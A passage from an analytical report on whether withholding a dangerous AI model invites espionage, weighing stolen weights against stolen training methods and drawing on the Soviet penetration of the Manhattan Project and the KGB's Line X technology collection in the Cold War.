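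Some analysts would rather protect the methods, often called algorithmic secrets, than the weights. RAND's report on these secrets, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, cites evidence from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023 that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Two years of such progress is three halvings, so a rival two years behind in methods would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. Stealing the methods would remove that disadvantage from every model the rival trains afterwards, a large benefit to a country that cannot buy enough chips. Eight is an upper limit because it assumes that the developer has published none of the improvements.

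The methods may also be easier to steal than the weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says their security is probably more neglected. *Situational Awareness* argues that developers should protect them at once, and predicts that weights will matter most as companies approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work.

But stolen methods are harder to use than stolen weights. The thief needs researchers who understand the methods, and then has to pay for a training run and wait for it to finish. The Washington Post article says stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left. This describes the leading Chinese developers better than most other possible thieves. An intelligence service that wants a particular hacking ability this year should still prefer the weights. Withholding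 the model also raises the value of the weights more than the value of the methods, because customers never had direct access to the methods.

### How quickly the prize loses value

Stolen weights remain usable indefinitely, but a rival gains less from them once it can download an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it counted back to the last date when no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than every closed model available on the earlier date.

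Open models are probably further behind than Epoch AI estimates, because it can't score models that developers keep to themselves. It also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A spy who gets the weights three months after the developer finishes training would have one month before anybody can download an equivalent if open models are four months behind, and five months if they are eight months behind.

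The amount a thief saves on training also shrinks over time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that the cost of training a model of a given level falls about fourfold a year, through a combination of better methods and cheaper chips. At that rate, weights that would save a thief $200 million today would save about $50 million a year from now.

A dangerous capability may hold its value longer than a general lead. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If developers also stop publishing the weights of their best hacking models, as China's draft export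 ban might encourage, a free equivalent could take much longer to arrive.

A stolen model's usefulness for hacking also depends on how secure the targets are. A thief can use the model to find flaws and break into networks during the months when nobody else has it, then keep that access after everyone has caught up. An older model remains useful where security flaws are fixed slowly. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

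A delay of months also helps the defenders, as AISI points out. If the partners in a restricted release have repaired many flaws by the time a thief can use the model, it will be just as capable but there will be fewer flaws left to exploit.

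## How did Soviet intelligence come to concentrate on the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-documented case of espionage against a breakthrough that its owners kept secret. The United States and Britain shared the work with each other but hid it from the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. By June 1945, before the first bomb had exploded, Soviet officers had papers describing its design. If keeping a breakthrough secret attracts spies, the effect should be easy to see in this case.

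Two Soviet services spied on the Manhattan Project, the GRU (military intelligence) and the civilian service that historians usually call the KGB, though it had other names at the time.

### The news reaches Moscow

Soviet physicists could learn without spies that an atomic bomb might be possible, because scientific journals had spread the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, to every country with physicists. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) drew on recent papers, most of them foreign, to argue that a chain reaction could work in one type of uranium, and urged the commissar to organise work on its military use. The first word of American and German nuclear programmes came from a 1940 New York Times article, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) in its summary of the historian David Holloway's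 book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

The first secret reports came a few months later from Britain, which had started its programme more than a year before the United States. In the summer of 1941, a committee of British scientists known as MAUD had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that a civil service informant told the Soviets within days of the government's decision to begin work. The Soviets also obtained a copy of the MAUD report, according to Readly's *The soviet union had invented the atomic bomb first* (2024). The most likely source is John Cairncross. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian John Earl Haynes describes him as secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the committee supervising the British programme.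 Cairncross passed on the reports that reached Hankey's office.

Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the reports were probably a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, until more material from Cairncross and from a source inside the British project changed his mind.

Historians can follow the next steps closely because Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, took 1,115 pages of notes from the service's files in the 1990s. However, the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online* says his access was "not unfettered". *Alexander Vassiliev*, a profile on a partisan website about the accused spy Alger Hiss, says he often copied only the documents that caught his eye.

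The first American report that Vassiliev copied into *Yellow Notebook No.1* dates from 24 November 1941. A New York doctor had heard from a friend, a scientist at Columbia University, about an explosive so powerful that the aircraft dropping it would need time to get 200 miles away. In March 1942 a KGB courier visited Clarence Hiskey, a communist chemist at Columbia, and scoffed when Hiskey described a bomb that could destroy New York. Hiskey lost his temper, told him much more, and then swore him to silence.

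KGB headquarters replied on 5 April 1942. It judged Hiskey's account basically accurate but exaggerated, and noted that Britain, Germany and the United States were all working intensively on the problem. It also sent seven questions, including how the Americans separated the useful kind of uranium from the rest, how they planned to detonate the bomb, who was working on its casing, and how far the Germans had got. These questions were a collection requirement, and the KGB issued them more than two years before it had anyone at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Americans designed the bomb.

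### Flerov's inference from silence

In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flerov worked out, without access to any intelligence, that the Americans had a secret nuclear programme. Flerov, who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army when he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and that their governments had classified the results, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin and recommended that Soviet research resume.

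He was right. American physicists had stopped publishing their fission work for security reasons. The lack of any American response to the paper on spontaneous fission helped to convince the Soviets that a secret project existed, although JF Ptak Science Books points out that the pact between Stalin and Hitler gave Americans another reason not to reply. The missing articles, which it took a specialist to notice, were better evidence because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics only two or three years earlier, and a whole field does not usually go quiet at once.

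Cairncross had revealed the Western programmes to the Soviet leadership the year before Flerov's letter, but the letter may have helped to settle the doubts of officials who distrusted their own spies. According to an archivist's note on a Soviet letter in the Wilson Center's digital archive, both intelligence reports and Stalin's own scientists persuaded him to start a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. An AI developer that abruptly stops publishing on a subject would give a rival's researchers the kind of clue Flerov had, even if it never announced the model.

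### Kurchatov's questions and Enormoz

On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The project began modestly under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who took charge of a new laboratory. By February 1943 its staff had only a draft design for uranium-separation equipment that they should have built by 1 January, according to the Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc of the State Committee* (1943).

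The order to the scientists soon led headquarters to ask its spies for more. On 28 November 1942, Vassiliev records, it told its London station to take immediate measures to get more material on uranium, because the leadership intended to make a decision of national importance. Kurchatov assessed the material as it came in, and each batch helped him decide what to ask for next. In March 1943 he reviewed the British papers for Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister responsible, and asked what the Americans had found out about element 94, which they had named plutonium. It offered a second route to a bomb, one that didn't require separating uranium isotopes. By the middle of the year he was stressing to Pervukhin the great value of 237 further documents on plutonium and enriched uranium.

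In August 1943 the KGB made the operation, code-named Enormoz ("Enormous"), the main priority for its scientific and technical officers in Britain and the United States. That month Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, complained that the KGB and the GRU were wasting effort and risking exposure by trying to recruit the same few scientists, and he asked to take over the GRU's agents.

Although the project was a priority, the KGB was slow to get results in America. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that it never made successful contact with any of the scientists headquarters had named at the start, and he calls 1941 to 1943 "barren years" for the service there. Its best information about American work came from London. Britain and the United States exchanged technical reports, and Bertel Broda, a communist scientist in Cambridge, had access to the American ones. Broda had written an account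 of the project for the Soviets on his own initiative before any officer met him. In 1944 a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library where the laboratory kept its reports, and the KGB copied the key. As late as November 1944, according to Vassiliev's notes, most Soviet information on the American project still came through the British station.

### Four spies inside the American project

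Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, sought out Soviet intelligence through the Communist Party. Haynes dates this to 1943, but the KGB's summary, as Vassiliev copied it, dates his recruitment by the GRU to August 1941. Fuchs came to New York with a British delegation in late 1943, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB. Harry Gold, an American chemist and courier, met him early in 1944. By the end of March, Fuchs had supplied his own research on uranium separation and another 50 pages of material.

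In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and the KGB lost track of him for months. Gold found him again in February 1945, at his sister's home. Fuchs was by then working on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives, and he handed over notes. He refused a payment of $1,000. In June he gave Gold many more papers, including design material, and told him to expect a test around 10 July. (It took place on 16 July.)

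Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, had a harder time becoming a spy. In October 1944 he went to New York on leave and looked for a way to pass on information. The manager of a Soviet film company refused to listen and sent him to a journalist on a Russian-language newspaper, who took Hall's report on the laboratory and its scientists but did not introduce him to anyone. Hall then sent a friend, Saville Sax, to the Soviet consulate with a copy of the report. In the spring of 1945 Sax travelled to New Mexico, copied Hall's notes in milk onto a newspaper, and burned the originals. The officer in New York who had to develop the milk writing found it difficult but thought the contents very valuable.

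The army happened to send David Greenglass, a machinist, to Los Alamos, where he made parts for models of the implosion device. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a network of industrial spies. The KGB had briefed Rosenberg about the atomic project, so he understood at once what Greenglass must be working on. He recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who visited her husband in late 1944 and got his agreement to spy. Greenglass gave material to Gold in June 1945 and to Rosenberg in September. Vassiliev lists among Greenglass's papers a plan of the laboratory, 33 pages on a uranium bomb that the KGB rated highly valuable, and a 22-page description of the atomic bomb.

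The GRU recruited George Koval before the Manhattan Project existed. He was born in America, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, trained as an engineer in Moscow, and came back as an industrial spy. The US Army drafted him, gave him more technical training, and assigned him to radiation safety at the project's uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later at a site in Ohio. He stayed until 1946. *Atomic spies* credits him with information on polonium, a rare metal that helped start the chain reaction, but Haynes warns that little reliable evidence about GRU operations has come out. Los Alamos had at least one more spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer. *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, by Klehr and Haynes, traced his role decades later.

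The three KGB sources at Los Alamos did not know about one another, so officers could compare the accounts of a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist. This mattered because the service's chief had once suspected a hoax.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much espionage sped this up range from eighteen months to five years, according to *Atomic Secrets* (2016), from the history blog In American History. Without spies, the first test would therefore have come between early 1951 and the summer of 1954, possibly after Stalin's death in March 1953. Haynes thinks the bomb contributed to Stalin's decision to let North Korea attack the South in the summer of 1950. Even by the smallest estimate, Stalin would not have had the bomb by then without espionage.

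Espionage may have saved the Soviets a lot of money by showing them which American methods to avoid. The Americans tried several ways to separate uranium and to make plutonium, and some failed or cost far too much. In the Nuclear Museum interview, Haynes argues that the Soviets already knew the theory, learned from espionage which methods worked, and could therefore build a bomb for a fraction of the American cost in a country that the war had wrecked.

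But a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and no spy could send enough of either. The Soviet Union had to find uranium ore and build reactors and chemical plants. If this would have taken until 1949 in any case, then a bomb design delivered in 1945 saved less time than it seems to have done. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the high-priority industrial effort only from August 1945, after Hiroshima. Kurchatov had complained to Beria in September 1944 about the contrast between the colossal work abroad and the support he was getting. A KGB plan from the autumn of 1945 describes as many as 3,000 pages of stolen material in Kurchatov's laboratory as barely used. (The KGB had an interest in blaming the scientists, of course.)

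Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute in Russia after the Cold War over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for the Soviet bomb. National pride was involved because the dispute raised the question of whether Russia could do original work or always had to borrow from the West. An intelligence veteran offered a compromise in The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB West Was Used to Build Bomb*, saying that Soviet scientists could use the stolen material only because they had nearly reached the same point themselves.

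Stolen research can also waste time, because unfinished work may contain mistakes. Fuchs gave the Soviets early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, but the design did not work. Soviet scientists kept trying to make a version of it work until early 1954, according to Holloway, although their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a design of their own. Fuchs had also passed on an idea that later became central to the successful American design, but nobody on either side understood its importance at the time.

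### Did the American lead draw the spies?

KGB headquarters asked for details of the bomb in April 1942 and made the project a top priority in August 1943. Hall and Greenglass did not begin spying until late 1944, so volunteers were not the reason for the KGB's interest. But they supplied most of what it got from Los Alamos. Fuchs was already a spy when his job took him to America, Hall approached the KGB himself, and the army posted Greenglass to Los Alamos by chance.

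Effort still mattered, because an intelligence service has to be prepared to use good luck. Rosenberg recognised the value of his brother-in-law's job only because the KGB had told him what to look for. He also persuaded an engineer, Russell McNutt, to apply to Kellex, the company designing part of the Oak Ridge plant. A service that is unprepared can waste a volunteer. In the summer of 1944 somebody left a top secret document at the Soviet consulate in New York, and headquarters was furious that the officers there had neglected to find out who it was.

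It is less clear that an American lead caused the interest. The Soviets had been stealing American industrial secrets throughout the 1930s, and they expanded all their espionage in the United States after it entered the war. In 1942 they also asked about uranium work in Germany, whose army was deep inside the Soviet Union. Enormoz did not replace their other espionage, either. In March 1945 the New York station told headquarters that the station should aim for at least as much good material on the bomb as it already had on aircraft and radar.

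Soviet intelligence concentrated on the Manhattan Project mainly after Hiroshima. In August 1945 Fitin wrote that the bomb's use put Enormoz at the forefront of intelligence work. The KGB drew up plans for new technical stations in San Francisco, Canada, France and Germany, and considered sending 15 young scientists to Western universities for training. By then everyone knew that the bomb existed and worked. The bomb's proven capability is therefore a simpler explanation for this concentration than secrecy, and fits the evidence at least as well.

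Secrecy mattered more to some of the people who volunteered. Hall told the journalist, who had asked why he would reveal American secrets, that the Soviet Union was the only country he would trust with such a weapon. Since other countries would have it anyway, he thought the Soviets should know enough to avoid blackmail at the peace conference. He also pointed out that Britain was fully involved. His reasoning depended partly on the Soviet Union being excluded although it was an ally, and partly on a trust in the Soviet Union that few of his colleagues shared. Greenglass reported that left-leaning workers at Los Alamos resented the measures to keep information from the Russians, but such resentment rarely led to espionage. One of Hall's roommates complained about the secrecy and said he would tell the Soviets if he could, but when Hall hinted that he had done something about it, the man got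 scared and moved out.

Fuchs shows less sign of this motive. If the KGB's date is right, the GRU recruited him before the United States had a full-scale bomb project from which to exclude anyone. He did complain in 1944 that the Americans were withholding information, but from the British rather than the Soviets. The case of the physicist Alan Nunn May, who gave a Soviet contact small samples of uranium, is closer to Hall's. At the trial, Nunn May's lawyer said that a statement by Churchill about offering technical knowledge to Russia had influenced his client.

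### What security stopped

American security worked best when it could act on suspicion. The FBI was following Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, when it saw him meet Hiskey, whom the GRU had recruited while the KGB was still trying to. Without waiting for enough evidence to prosecute, the army called Hiskey up as a reserve officer and posted him to a remote base in Canada for the rest of the war. Klehr and Haynes, in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, describe how the FBI and the army identified both men years before the public heard of Fuchs or the Rosenbergs. KGB headquarters apparently never found out, and in August 1945 it was still scolding its New York station for the delay in recruiting Hiskey.

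The project also removed Joseph Weinberg, a physicist who offered to help a communist organiser in a house the FBI had bugged, and Martin Kamen, a chemist who had lunch with a KGB officer while two separate surveillance teams watched. Vetting kept others from applying. Hiskey offered to get his courier friend a job on the project, but decided not to recommend him after remembering that the friend had a record as a communist and that the FBI checked every worker. KGB headquarters later ruled out sending the courier for the same reason.

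Compartmentation, the practice of telling each worker only what the job requires, mostly slowed Soviet espionage down. Fences, censored mail and rare leave meant that a spy at Los Alamos might wait months to hand anything over. One KGB agent got a job at Oak Ridge on instructions in December 1944, and his controllers still had not contacted him by the following August. Headquarters received no account of the bombing of Hiroshima from the New York station and learned the details from an American press conference. Some obstacles had nothing to do with security. McNutt refused to move to Oak Ridge, despite offers of extra money, because he had a comfortable flat and $20,000 invested in a summer hotel.

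None of this kept three KGB sources out of the project's most important laboratory, partly because American counterintelligence was more concerned with other countries. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that counterintelligence ranked Germany first, Japan and Italy second, and the Soviet Union fourth.

Historians know of no successful German penetration of the Manhattan Project, and the Allies' Alsos mission found that the German bomb programme had not got far. Japan had no known source in the project either. Both countries evidently lacked the access to people that spying on it required. The FBI turned a German radio operator into a double agent almost as soon as he arrived, and then controlled what German spies in the United States could report. Germany also had few natural sympathisers in the project, because many of the leading scientists there had fled from Hitler or Mussolini. Germany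 and Japan lost their embassies and consulates in the United States when they went to war with it, whereas the Soviets, as allies, kept theirs and used them as bases for spying. The Soviets could also ask the American Communist Party for introductions.

### Differences from an AI company

The American government ran the Manhattan Project and had powers that no AI company has. It could put a suspected employee in uniform and send him to Canada, read its scientists' mail, and house them behind a fence. A company has to rely on contracts and dismissal. Companies also announce models they do not release, partly because they have customers and investors. The government tried to hide the bomb project altogether, and Soviet officers needed reports from several sources before they were sure it existed.

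The wartime alliance gave Soviet spies advantages that a rival of the United States could not expect today. They had diplomatic cover, American counterintelligence had other priorities, and treason was easier to justify. A Chinese officer looking for sources in an American AI company would face an FBI that already expects Chinese espionage. He would also have no equivalent of the American Communist Party, with its lists of scientists willing to work for nothing. An AI researcher who isn't a communist could still conclude, much as Hall did, that no one country or company should be alone in holding such a capability. But most of Hall's colleagues who disliked the secrecy did nothing about it.

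The atomic secrets also differed from model weights in that they could be passed on paper. Fuchs could hand over a useful part of the bomb's design this way, and Sax could copy Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk. A file of weights is far too large for that, so a spy inside an AI company would need access to the right computers or help from hackers. The atomic secrets were more like an AI developer's training methods, which a thief would still have to use to build a model. The Soviet Union took more than four years after Fuchs's delivery of June 1945 to produce its own bomb.

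Stolen weights would involve no such wait, but an intelligence service would have less time to get them. The KGB received its first material from Fuchs in America almost two years after its first list of questions. That was soon enough, because the American monopoly lasted until 1949. If the best AI developers are only months ahead of their rivals, a service that starts recruiting when it hears about a withheld model will probably be too late, so it would do better to have sources in place already.

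## What did the KGB do when Western technology was closed off?

In 1944 Theodore Hall had to search New York for a Soviet contact who would take his information. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a permanent organisation for collecting foreign technology, with written orders, a budget and annual reports. Western governments sold the Soviet Union some technologies, embargoed others and changed the rules several times. If closing a legitimate channel pushes a state towards theft, this organisation's behaviour should show it.

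### From an engineer's request to a KGB assignment

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) decided what to collect. It brought together the heads of the main defence ministries and coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The fullest public description of its methods is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a 1985 white paper from the Reagan administration's Office of the Secretary of Defense.

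An engineer who wanted a Western document or machine asked his ministry for it. The VPK turned requests from 12 industries into collection requirements, set their priorities and spending limits, and assigned each to one or more collectors. A requirement could name the company that had the item, and sometimes a person. In the mid-1970s, for example, the VPK told the KGB to get documents on several models of IBM's 370 computer for the radio industry. It named IBM as the source and excluded material on the operating system from before 1974.

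The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year to acquire Western technology, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense converts to $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. It budgeted over 50,000 roubles (about $140,000) for documents on the American space shuttle's control system, over 200,000 for research on missile defence, and over 1.25 million for a MK 46 torpedo. Each year the ministries evaluated what they received, and the VPK reported the results to the Communist Party's Central Committee and sent copies to the collectors.

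Directorate T handled the KGB's part of the work and had about 1,000 officers. Nearly 300 of them served abroad, where they were called Line X and usually posed as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had no specialist branch like this, but all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad collected scientific information as part of their jobs. For five of the 12 industries, the GRU probably filled between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB. The Polish, Hungarian and East German services worked on the same requirements, as did Soviet scientific bodies and the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

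The VPK mostly wanted a single example of a machine to study or copy. A separate programme under the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services supplied factories with Western production equipment in bulk. It bought some of the equipment legally and had middlemen smuggle the rest.

### Vetrov's papers and the 1985 figures

Western governments first saw this system in detail through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. He volunteered to spy for France and gave its intelligence service, which called him Farewell, 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981, according to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations and contained over 100 leads to the people those officers had recruited.

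Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House, had suspected such an effort since the early 1970s. Officials responsible for American intelligence requirements had told him that they had no evidence, no sources and no interest.

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and collectors fully or partly met about a third of them, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The rest stayed on the list. Weiss puts the share met at two-thirds to three-quarters. Both figures could be right if his covers a longer period. If collectors met a third of the outstanding items on a fixed list each year, they would have met about 70% of the list after three years (1 − (2/3)³).

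The number of requirements grew by about 15% a year. The Pentagon says this was because Soviet weapons designers continued to rely on Western ideas, and because collectors' successes encouraged the designers to ask for more. It does not mention tighter Western controls as a cause, although President Carter had cancelled several computer sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An average growth rate cannot show whether requirements increased faster when sales stopped. It also measures only what engineers wanted, and the effort to get it may have grown more slowly.

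About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that Soviet collectors acquired each year were unclassified. For a time, reports by NASA and its contractors were their most important unclassified source on aerospace. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimates that about 76% of the acquisitions the Soviets judged most significant for military research were probably classified, embargoed or under some other Western control. Intelligence services, including the allied ones, filled 60 to 70% of all the requirements that collectors fully met, and about 90% of the most significant ones. The scientific bodies filled about 20% of the total and 5% of the most significant.

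These percentages fit the idea that a state uses spies for what it cannot get openly. But they would look much the same if Western governments restricted the most useful technology and the Soviets sent their best collectors after it because it was useful. The most significant requirements were also few, making up 5 to 10% of the roughly 3,500 that the collectors fully met between 1976 and 1980, or about 175 to 350.

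The officials who published the figures had a motive to stress the threat, since the Pentagon wanted tighter export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told reporters, "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". His department would not explain how it had obtained the Soviet estimates, and denied that it had timed the release to affect Reagan's summit with Mikhail Gorbachev two months later. But in the Air & Space Forces Association's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), a former White House intelligence official who had studied Vetrov's papers recalls that the FBI concluded others were overstating the losses.

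The Soviet officials who produced the original numbers had reasons to exaggerate. According to KGB defectors, Line X boasted that its haul was sometimes worth more than the KGB's annual budget. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but still considers the estimates conservative. The most striking is that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet radar designers five years. If the figures came mainly from Vetrov, who was in prison by the end of 1982, those for the "early 1980s" can cover only a year or two.

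### Did the collectors follow the lead or the money?

The white paper also ranks the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors by how often the Soviets named them as sources of technology they needed. *The KGB's Top Fifteen* (Harper's, 1986) reprinted the top of the list as a ranking by priority, but the list counts only mentions. A selection from it shows how this ranking compares with one by contract value.

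| Contractor | Rank by Soviet mentions | Rank by Pentagon contracts, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 1 | 4 |
| Boeing | 2 | 5 |
| Lockheed | 3 | 6 |
| General Dynamics | 8 | 1 |
| Du Pont | 10 | 80 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 13 | 71 |
| IBM | 19 | 15 |
| Control Data | 30 | 64 |
| Tenneco | 31 | 8 |
| Maersk Line | not named | 28 |

The six largest contractors are all in the Soviets' top eight. Across the 15 largest, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Large contractors presumably came up often because they made more of what Soviet engineers wanted.

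The exceptions suggest that the engineers cared more about technology than contract size. Du Pont ranked 80th by contracts but made Kevlar, a strong fibre that the Soviets used as the basis for a missile casing. MIT did research that the engineers wanted on alloys, aerodynamics and lasers. Maersk, a shipping company, had large contracts but apparently nothing for a weapons designer to copy.

A count of names is a poor measure of how much an item mattered. IBM ranked only 19th, even though the Soviets modelled their main family of computers on IBM's. The ranking also leaves out any company whose Pentagon contracts were too small, however advanced its technology. It includes the supercomputer maker Control Data but not its better-known rival, Cray.

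The West's technological lead was spread over hundreds of companies and universities, and so was Soviet collection. The Soviets targeted about 20 American universities in the late 1970s and over 60 in the early 1980s. They singled out one company mainly when they wanted a particular product, as with the IBM 370. The only developer with a dangerous AI model would be in IBM's position if a rival state wanted that model, though the state's intelligence service would still have other intelligence requirements to fill.

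When Line X collectors could not get something in the United States, they often found the same item in Europe or Japan, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, recalled paying an engineer perhaps $100,000 for something that cost $5 million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says joint production with foreign firms made more American military technology obtainable abroad. It estimates that the Soviet and East European services supplied about 10,000 classified Western documents on technology a year, only a small percentage of them from Soviet operations inside the United States.

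### What happened when sales stopped

Weiss gives computers as his example of a closed channel. He led the study behind a March 1974 presidential order that, he says, prohibited the export of the largest computers and "eliminated the West as an open source". Soviet engineers would have to design their own, and Line X would have to steal whatever they could not develop.

The order itself was less strict. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the limit on computers that companies could sell to communist countries through a routine procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials were to review anything more powerful case by case and allow it only for demonstrably peaceful uses. (The published text omits a table of permitted sales, which may have set a firmer limit.) American companies sold the Soviet Union some of the world's most powerful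 civilian computers during the détente of the 1970s, when its relations with the West eased, according to an article by the historian Mario Daniels reprinted by the German academic exchange service, DAAD (2024).

NSDM 247, issued in 1974, loosened the rules for finished computers but left the means to design and manufacture them closed, as before. The Soviet Union and its allies had started developing computers modelled on IBM's in 1969, and the Soviet leadership had set up Directorate T in 1970. The earlier closure may well have been a reason for both decisions, but the 1974 order came too late to be one.

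According to Weiss, Line X never obtained a supercomputer design, and Soviet engineers could not build a supercomputer on their own, although their leaders thought a superpower ought to have one. He does not report how hard Line X tried. In 1985, the white paper still predicted that the Soviets would go after supercomputers. Even a design might not have been enough, because Soviet industry was weak at mass-producing advanced devices. Chips were also getting harder to copy as they came to contain hundreds of thousands of connections.

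Silicon is a better test, because the West first sold it freely and then stopped. Before 1980 the Soviets bought hundreds of tons of the pure silicon used to make chips, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted sales, the Soviets kept buying it and smuggled it in, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The office doesn't report how much they smuggled or what they paid, so the case shows that their method changed but not how much more effort it took.

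The smugglers were usually businessmen who worked for a fee or commission. Richard Mueller, a West German, dealt with Soviet trade officials in Moscow and at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. Then Sweden and West Germany seized much of a shipment that included seven large American computers, which his dummy companies had bought for South Africa and West Germany. The Soviet office that seems to have managed this trade was staffed largely by intelligence officers and grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983. These staffing figures are a rare direct measure of effort, but the period includes both the opening of détente and the tighter controls that followed.

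The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) contains the clearest statement that closed channels led to spying. The Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology arranged scientific agreements with Western countries and controlled the foreign currency for legal purchases. If it could not get a technology by open or legal means, it assigned the job to Soviet intelligence. The CIA does not count how often this happened, but it describes a similar pattern in microelectronics, where the Soviets illegally acquired what they could not get legally.

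The VPK did not always wait for a purchase to fail before turning to the KGB, though. In the early 1980s, it gave both the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB a requirement for an American machine that tested computer memory chips. It gave the requirement for IBM documents to the KGB, and the white paper records no earlier attempt to buy them. The Soviets often used spying alongside other methods.

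The Soviets could also settle for a substitute. The CIA reports that when the United States embargoed equipment they wanted for oceanographic survey ships, they installed West European equipment instead. Losing access to foreign technology can also lead a country to develop more of its own. *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on export controls in the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy, which covers much more than espionage.

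Smuggling and substitution worked because the West had closed its markets to one group of buyers while other customers could still get the goods. Mueller, for example, could order a computer through South Africa. Chinese developers used false accounts and resellers in a similar way to get access to Claude, but nobody can order a withheld model through a third country.

Classified weapons research was closer to a withheld model, and the Soviet bloc relied on human sources to get it. James Harper, an American engineer, gave Polish intelligence dozens of documents on missile defence. He got them through the woman he later married, who had access to a contractor's work. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, sold the Poles information that the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated saved the Soviets about five years. The American government had never offered the Soviet Union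 this research, so neither case can show whether spying increased after a channel closed.

### How open channels helped the spies

Détente was supposed to give the Soviet Union legitimate access to Western technology, and it also gave Line X a legal way into American companies. From 1972, Soviet specialists came to the United States to visit firms and laboratories under new scientific agreements. Weiss says that about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer and electronics industries got visas to see a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

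Trade also gave communist countries access to Western technology. The CIA counted about 30 companies in the United States that these countries owned. Because the companies were legally American, they could buy restricted technology and study it, as long as they did not export it. They could also employ spies. The CIA describes a Hughes engineer, evidently Bell, whose suspected Polish handler worked for a Polish-owned company in Illinois.

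Academic exchanges also worried American officials. In each of two years around 1980, they judged over a third of 50 proposed research visits completely unacceptable because of the technology the visitors might take home. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found a rough correlation between what the VPK wanted from particular American universities and how many Soviet-bloc scientists with relevant backgrounds visited them. But it had little evidence that the VPK gave individual visitors assignments, and scientists would visit universities that were strong in their subject anyway.

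*Cold War Computer Arms Race* argues from this history that cooperation between rivals makes theft easier, and that the United States repeated the mistake with China. In the calculation of how much spying best serves a state, legitimate channels such as visits and trade offices lower the value of theft, but they also make the same amount of spying yield more. Closing them removes both effects, so spying could increase or decrease.

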